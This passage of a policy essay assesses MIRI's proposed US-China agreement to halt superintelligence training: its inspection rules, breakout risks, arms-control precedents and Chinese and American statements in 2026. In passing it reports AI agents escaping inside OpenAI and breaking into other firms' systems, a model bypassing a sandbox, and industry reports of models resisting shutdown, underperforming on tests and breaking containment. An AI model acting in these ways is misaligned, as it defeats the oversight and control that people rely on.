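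MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. No country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so even this better rule doesn't guarantee that countries will request inspections. The veto also weakens an argument in MIRI's later work. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* judges that an operation spread over many small sites would very probably be discovered, partly because the United States and China could inspect places they suspect. Under the agreement's text, neither can do so without the other's approval.

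If China refused an inspection, the United States would still have several means of its own:

- Its inspectors would remain at China's declared sites and could refuse approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.
- The technical body would have to pass all its information to Washington unfiltered.
- American satellites and spies could keep looking, and China would already have promised not to hide violations from them.
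- With credible evidence, the United States could take protective actions without the council's permission.

The council reviews protective actions afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States could block any criticism of its own strike, and China could do the same after attacking an American data centre.

These powers make defection risky, but they omit the most important step in a crisis, which is a neutral way to check Washington's intelligence after a country refuses an inspection. Washington could choose among punishments without knowing whether that intelligence was right. The refusal would prove little, because an honest government might also keep foreigners out of a weapons laboratory. The agreement could address this by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States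 and Russia, allowed eighteen a year.

The incentive to cheat depends heavily on the chance of getting caught, which Scher and colleagues do not estimate. They write that it is hard to predict how well the measures would work. They also concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

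### Breakout and withdrawal

A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to race would have little reason to comply. It could expel the inspectors and start training on the chips at its declared sites.

Running at half speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in just over three weeks. Other countries would know at once that something was wrong but have only weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues accept this short breakout time so that people can keep using existing AI. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

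They mention some intermediate options, including kill switches that let each country shut off the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Either would be less dangerous than bombing. But the hardware isn't secure enough yet, and neither government will be keen to let its main rival shut off its computers. Barnett and colleagues outline another plan, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which rivals could easily verify. That would limit how far a defector could expand but leave existing chips in place.

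MIRI's draft relies mainly on denying chips and chipmaking machines to countries that never join. This could hold back a small state for years. It would be less effective against China after a withdrawal, because China already makes AI chips and would keep its factories if it ignored the withdrawal rules.

### The arms-control record

Nuclear treaties are the best precedent for the chip rules. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each agreed to retire more than four thousand warheads. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Missiles are large, countable and hard to move unseen. Big data centres are also large and countable, and they can't be moved.

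Research on algorithms looks more like biological weapons work, which needs little space and resembles legitimate science. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but had no right to inspect the site. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. MIRI's design would have done better in some ways, because it provides for routine inspectors and asylum for defectors, but its consensus rule would also have let Moscow refuse a visit to Sverdlovsk.

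Detecting a violation doesn't necessarily stop it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It failed to bring Russia back into compliance and left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement would have to resolve violations far faster than that.

New START also expired, in February 2026, with no successor. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. China was never a party to the treaty. It has accepted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has never let American inspectors check its nuclear arsenal, and MIRI is asking for something comparably intrusive.

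### The staged path and the models of late 2026

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, and they sketch one possible route. The United States and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and each begins tracking its own chips. They then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits while testing inspection methods on each other, and the full agreement follows.

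A gradual approach suits two governments that distrust each other, and the early steps would be useful even if no others followed. But it is slow. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and Scher warns that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre first.

Delay also undermines the plan's central assumption, that governments can focus on controlling training. The agreement takes this approach because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Scher and colleagues wrote that if a model could already cause catastrophe in use, or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models.

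The models of late 2026 have probably passed that point. Agents like those that broke loose inside OpenAI this year can also write code and run experiments for AI research, and a cap on new training would not restrict existing models. The July 2026 version of Scher and colleagues' paper still calls the plan technically sufficient "if implemented today", the same wording as in November 2025, but that claim is much harder to defend now.

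Controlling how models are used would require more intrusive inspection. Bandwidth limits slow training but let finished models run, so they would not stop thousands of copies of a model from doing AI research. Inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, which could expose company and military secrets. Developers could train their models to refuse such research, but anyone with a downloaded copy could train the refusal away with far less than 10^22 FLOP.

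A halt that began now might also require withdrawing some of the AI that people already use, so both countries would give up more by signing. A government could also cheat without training anything, by secretly keeping a copy of a strong model. Many of the large models that anyone can download can run on sixteen H100s, which is few enough to stay outside the monitored sites.

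## What China and the United States have said and done

MIRI's plan requires China and the United States to accept each other's inspectors. The advocates' main evidence that Beijing might agree is in MIRI's July 2026 memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, updated in October. According to MIRI, China's willingness to talk began with its 2017 national AI plan. That plan also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Beijing has wanted both to govern AI and to lead in it from the start.

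### Officials and scholars

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. He also wanted laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". In November 2024, he had agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. China's premier, Li Qiang, called in July 2025 for a global framework as soon as possible. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

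MIRI's October update adds perhaps the memo's most useful item, a September document from TC260, the committee that sets China's main cybersecurity and AI standards. It said AI was showing a self-accelerating trend that included "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that the speed and direction of this might exceed human control. It listed deception and disobedience among the risks, and discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on tests or broke out of containment. TC260 ranks far below Xi, but its concerns are more specific than his and closer to MIRI's.

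None of these official positions proposes a halt. A government can insist on human control and still build a superintelligence if it expects to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could control one, so they would still have to persuade Xi that his requirement of human control rules out building it.

Some Chinese scholars go much further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and he signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. His signature is the only support for an actual pause that the memo cites. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as the country's AI safety institute.

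State media also sometimes publish these views. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argued for putting safety first and asked what would happen if a superintelligence turned out to be malevolent. The newspaper added that his views were not necessarily its own. The Party evidently permits the discussion, but it doesn't necessarily agree with him.

### Rules inside China

The evidence only partly supports PauseAI's case that China would be receptive. China regulates chatbots strictly. Its rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of that month, after months of limiting it to invited users, so PauseAI's date of September 2023 is about right. But the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, and a halt would have to cover those too.

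The claim that China raised a possible pause at the Security Council is weaker. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said in July 2023 that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to the memo. He had just called for testing AI throughout its life cycle, so he seems to have meant shutting down a dangerous system more than stopping research.

Chinese regulators have nevertheless been planning for loss of control since at least 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework issued that September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its drafters could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and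 other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and say that users should keep the final decision.

These documents are mostly guidance. A Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said in August that China was still speeding up research into a broader AI law. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. MIRI's plan would require more intrusive monitoring, done partly by foreigners.

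Enforcement has been uneven and has concentrated on what the public sees. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. It can act on a large scale, but thousands of products had reached users without following the rules. Dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory is harder to police. In August 2026, three months after the guidelines on agents, British testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

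### The slowdown that Beijing rejected

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on leading AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. The slowdown he proposed fell well short of the halt MIRI wants, but the essay gave Beijing an occasion to respond to the general idea of slowing AI development.

China's Foreign Ministry responded by accusing Amodei of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Days later, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American executives of trying to keep their market dominance and pointed out that their companies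 were still adding computing power and preparing new models.

Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. From Beijing's perspective, the package combined a voluntary slowdown for American companies with compulsory restrictions on Chinese ones.

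China's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an offer that bound both countries equally. It does support Yudkowsky's 2023 warning that China must not see the United States as seeking an advantage. No American government has yet offered China a mutual halt, so the claim that China would refuse to sign one is untested.

Beijing also worried about different dangers. The day after Amodei's essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published one that named six main risks from AI but didn't mention human extinction. One of the six was the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen put social stability first, because of deepfakes and influence operations, and cyber threats second.

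### The September summit

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS saw no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

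The White House described the channel as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and scheduled another exchange for November. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. She said this makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

China's account of the talks emphasized misuse. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse". Governments do not have to limit their own training runs to cooperate against terrorists or criminals who use AI. Neither leader showed interest in such a limit, and *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both rebuffed calls from American technology companies to slow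 down.

An incident channel would still be useful. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Chinese officials would need to know quickly that the US government hadn't ordered it. This is realistic, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into other companies' systems that summer. But the channel would let officials explain an incident after it happened, and wouldn't show either side what the other was training.

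The White House also said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers this name and has told the United Nations that US government documents will use it. He uses it for all AI, including today's chatbots. The advocates use almost the same word for AI that nobody has built, so a treaty banning superintelligence could now sound to an American official like a ban on the whole AI industry.

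### Qiushi, new chip rules and Shenzhen

The Chinese statement closest to the advocates' position was an article published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. It discussed an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities, in which AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

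*Qiushi* matters because officials read it for signs of the Party's thinking. It also publishes arguments that never become policy, and some readers may take this one as the journal's own view. The article doesn't call for slowing AI development. I still think it is a real shift, because two months earlier the security minister listed the country's main AI risks without mentioning extinction.

On the same day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, with a licence, but Bessent said they were ordering few because China is trying to build its own.

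These restrictions reduce the computing power available for a Chinese AI project, which would help if China refused to join a future treaty. But they also give China another reason to develop a chip industry that foreigners can't monitor, and MIRI's plan works best when a few known factories supply everyone. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators broadly expected that further curbs would make the country's companies more self-sufficient.

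Washington is already restricting remote access to American chips, which also undercuts Soares's idea of letting other countries use them remotely during a halt.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was their third of the year and was warm despite the chip dispute. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

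The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He has not explained what these would be, and China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail. Guardrails between two countries are compatible with Trump's dislike of global rules. They could be a first step on MIRI's path to a treaty, which also starts with the United States and China, or they could be limited to a hotline and a promise.

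As an example, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which is a large difference. Either version goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither limits how powerful AI models can become. Bessent also said that competition would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

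### Other reasons to talk about safety

Beijing also has diplomatic reasons to talk about AI safety. China prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, where it can present itself as a spokesman for developing countries. At the Shanghai conference in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. If it wants to lead these countries, it benefits from sounding responsible, particularly when the American president rejects global rules.

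The Party also has domestic reasons to talk about controlling AI. It wants AI to obey its developers and the developers to obey the state. Rules written for that purpose can resemble safety rules, and they give the government power over laboratories. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July report that regulators were considering restrictions on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A state that can impose such restrictions could probably enforce a halt on its own companies, but it might also be treating their best models as strategic assets.

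Chinese companies are openly pursuing the recursive self-improvement that TC260 and *Qiushi* warn about, and are not acting as though a halt were coming. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, a leading AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". American companies are doing the same, so this doesn't show that China is unusually reckless. The warnings have not yet changed what laboratories are allowed to attempt.

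The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argued in a 2025 analysis that the Party-state sees general AI as attainable and necessary, disputing the view that Beijing only wants practical applications. According to the analysis, the Party-state builds computing centres and funds research, while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that the "ultimate goal" is artificial superintelligence. His remark seems to conflict with the impression that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI but not in anything beyond it. He may have been speaking partly to investors, but treaty inspectors would have to assume he meant it.

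### Washington as an obstacle

Treaty advocates can reply that Washington is at least as large an obstacle as Beijing, and the events of 2026 support them. Xi has asked repeatedly for a global framework, while Trump has opposed one. In September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". His opposition makes it awkward for the US government to use the common American argument that a treaty is pointless because China would refuse it.

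Xi's framework is vague, and China risks little by proposing rules that it expects Washington to reject. If an American president accepted the idea, Beijing would have to say whether it would let foreigners into its data centres, and none of the statements in MIRI's memo indicates whether it would. The two governments also reinforce each other's reluctance, because American officials cite Chinese progress as a reason to race and Chinese commentators cite chip controls as proof of American motives.

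American policy may be easier to change than Chinese policy, at least in public. Al Jazeera reported that US lawmakers proposed sweeping AI restrictions, including a ban on superintelligence, in the week of the September summit. Trump's party lost ground in November's midterm elections. But the president would have to negotiate a treaty, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress votes on treaties, but it follows the Party's lead. If Xi became convinced, he could move faster than any American president, though outsiders would find it harder to tell whether he was convinced.

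### The first steps on MIRI's path

The early steps of MIRI's staged path are a fairer test of the two governments than a full halt.

| Step in MIRI's path | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets | No public promise |
| Each country tracks its own chips | Tighter US restrictions on chips for China, but no matching commitment to track them |
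| Secure lines between officials | Agreement in September on a channel for AI incidents |
| Confidential yearly reports on the most consequential systems | No public commitment |
| Warnings of large training runs | No public commitment |
| Negotiated limits, with trial inspections | No negotiations on training limits; Trump opposes global rules |

Only the incident channel clearly matches a step on the path, and that step is in the second stage. The understanding on military decisions resembles the first-stage promises, since each government would restrain itself without inspections, but it covers a different danger. This is progress from a year earlier, when there was no channel. At the same pace, limits on training would be years away, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

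A promise on cyberattacks may be the easiest next step. Chen wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and Bessent complains that attackers are using dangerous Chinese models. Both governments therefore fear cyberattacks that use the other country's AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could make such a promise without agreeing to admit inspectors. Checking it would be difficult because governments routinely deny cyberattacks, but breaking it would do less damage than violating a halt on AI development.
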